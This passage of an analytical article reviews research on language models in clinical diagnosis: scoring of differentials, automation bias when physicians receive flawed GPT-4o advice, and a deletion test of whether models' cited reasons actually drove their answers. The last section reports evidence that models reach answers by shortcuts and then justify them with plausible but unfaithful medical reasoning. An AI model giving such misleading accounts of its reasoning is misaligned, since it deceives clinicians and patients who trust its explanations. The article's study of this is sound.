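Brodeur and colleagues found a similar contrast in a stronger model, o1-preview, on the Healer cases. Its R-IDEA scores were near-perfect, but the model showed no significant gain in the share of cannot-miss diagnoses it listed at triage. The list of cannot-miss diagnoses for each case came from the earlier GPT-4 study, and three attendings had verified it.

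The share of must-not-miss diagnoses that o1-preview included varied widely across the 18 cases, with the middle half ranging from 0.62 to 1.0. So in four or five cases, it left out more than a third of these diagnoses. Only two of its 80 answers scored below the maximum of 10 on R-IDEA, so at least two of these incomplete differentials must have received full marks.

The scores don't contradict each other, because R-IDEA has no item for which diseases are on the list. If the long chest-pain explanation had never mentioned aortic dissection, the disease the man had, it would still have scored 10. It would still have a full summary, a ranked differential, two findings for the leading diagnosis and two about pulmonary embolism.

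Counting dangerous diagnoses also has a weakness, because a writer can raise the count by listing more of them. Brodeur and colleagues write in their preprint that simple accuracy does not capture how much diagnoses differ in severity. A count from a fixed list captures some of that difference, and polished prose can't raise it.

### Right at the end, incomplete at the start

A correct final diagnosis does not guarantee a good differential either. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90%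 of the time but failed on the differential more than 80% of the time.

The 80% sounds worse than it is. The manual's questions ask the reader to select every option that applies. A model passed only if it named all the right options and none of the wrong ones. Suppose that a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is

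$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

so it would fail 80% of such questions while getting most of every answer right. In the same study, average accuracy across all types of question was between 81% and 90%. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest area, with accuracy about 21 percentage points lower than for the final diagnosis in the researchers' regression.

Rao and colleagues argue that the models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it lists too many diseases or too few. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and only one medical student marked each response.

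No physicians answered the questions, so the study can't show whether doctors would have done better. In the emergency-department experiment, o1 had its largest leads over physicians at the first two stages, when little was known about the patient. Both results can be true because early diagnosis is hard for both models and doctors, and the Bond score, unlike the manual's questions, does not penalise an incomplete list.

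For graders, the gap between the two kinds of question matters more than the exact failure rate. By the last stage, the test results may make one disease so obvious that a model can name it without having weighed the alternatives well. Graders who check only the final diagnosis would miss that weakness.

### Acting on advice with planted errors

Physicians who use AI advice can't check it against a known correct diagnosis. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how well they handle this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted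 errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was twice the average loss, or about 28 points on the reasoning score after adjustment. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger still, because consulting it was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group did so.

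The trial measured participants' reliance on AI and did not ask them to rate GPT-4o's explanations. Three other physicians graded the participants' own answers without knowing which group each came from, as the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, had specified. A participant might have thought the AI's argument was weak and still adopted its diagnosis to save time, or might have copied the diagnosis without reading the argument. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

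The study also cannot show that fluent writing caused the mistakes, although NEJM Clinician describes the problem as a "fluency trap". The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not how well it read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice that consisted of little more than a category for each mammogram. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Physicians can evidently rely too much on a machine even without persuasive prose.

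#### Wrong reasons and radiologists' decisions

A separate experiment looked at whether physicians react to errors in the explanation itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI advice. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked differential with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument.

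When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis at these rates:

| Format of the advice | Explanation correct | Explanation also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked differential | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | No such cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues found that the correctness of the explanation had little overall effect on whether radiologists agreed with the advice. Radiologists who received a wrong explanation were no more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis. They may not have noticed the faulty reasoning, but a radiologist who reaches the same diagnosis from the scan will agree with the advice regardless of the explanation.

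The format seems to have mattered more. The step-by-step arguments and ranked differentials were about equally long, averaging 189 and 209 words, so length doesn't explain the difference between them. But GPT-4's top choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the ranked differential and four with the step-by-step argument. A few cases with especially tempting wrong answers could have produced much of the difference.

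Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were also the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing the reasoning helps physicians correct the model's mistakes. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with this format, while its top choice in the ranked differential was right in 65%. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, but not when they kept only the cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format. That smaller comparison left out the cases where the format could have helped most.

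### Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Only an experiment can show whether a model used the argument it gave. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran one on six language models and 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted the text about one of those concepts and asked the question again, repeating this for each concept. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as one that had influenced it:

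$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changed the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

In the paper's example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted low parathyroid hormone, a feature of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts. Deleting the facial features left the answer unchanged, but deleting the heart defect changed it. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.60.

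Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. The average score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. They acknowledge that the test examines the models' outputs and cannot show how the models produce them.

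#### Why a deletion test can mislead

Removing one finding at a time can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose a model diagnoses the dissection from both the character of the pain and the difference in arm pressures, and either alone would be enough. Deleting either finding leaves the other, so the diagnosis stays the same and both appear unused, even though the model used both.

This could explain much of the surprising result for correct answers. Models tend to get a question right when several clues point the same way, so deleting any one of them doesn't change the answer. They tend to get it wrong when the evidence is closely balanced and a small change can alter the answer. Scores did rise with question difficulty, as they would if this explanation were right, although only 23 questions counted as hard.

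Chance can distort the score in the other direction, because language models may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Some answers would therefore have changed without any deletion. OpenBioLLM-8B, the least accurate of the six models, changed its answer after about 28% of deletions. When the researchers repeated the original questions, about 27% of its answers differed from its most common answer to the same question. If the deletion test allowed the same random variation, that model's score may be almost entirely due to chance. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 33% and 8%, so most of its changes probably resulted from the deletions.

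Some of the cited concepts are also hard to delete. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini listed DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism among its reasons. Neither is a finding in the condensed case printed in the paper, and hypoparathyroidism is another name for the answer. Yet both counted as genuine causes, and without them the score would have been one out of three.

Bolla and colleagues also compared the concepts that different models listed as reasons for their answers. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists overlapped by only 8.8%. The researchers take this as a warning against trusting an answer just because two models agree on it. The warning is sensible, but the overlap is weak evidence for it, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% between runs. Either the models cite different reasons each time or the comparison counts a reworded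 reason as a new one.

A better test would delete findings singly and in pairs, and compare the results with those from deleting a finding the model had not cited. Running each version many times would separate the effect of a deletion from random variation. Researchers could then measure how much deleting each finding changes the probability of the answer, rather than only whether the answer changes.

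The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often explanations are faithful, but high ratings still do not show that an explanation is faithful. A physician who sees only the finished text cannot run even the crude version of this test, and two models could write identical explanations when only one of them had used the reasons it gave.
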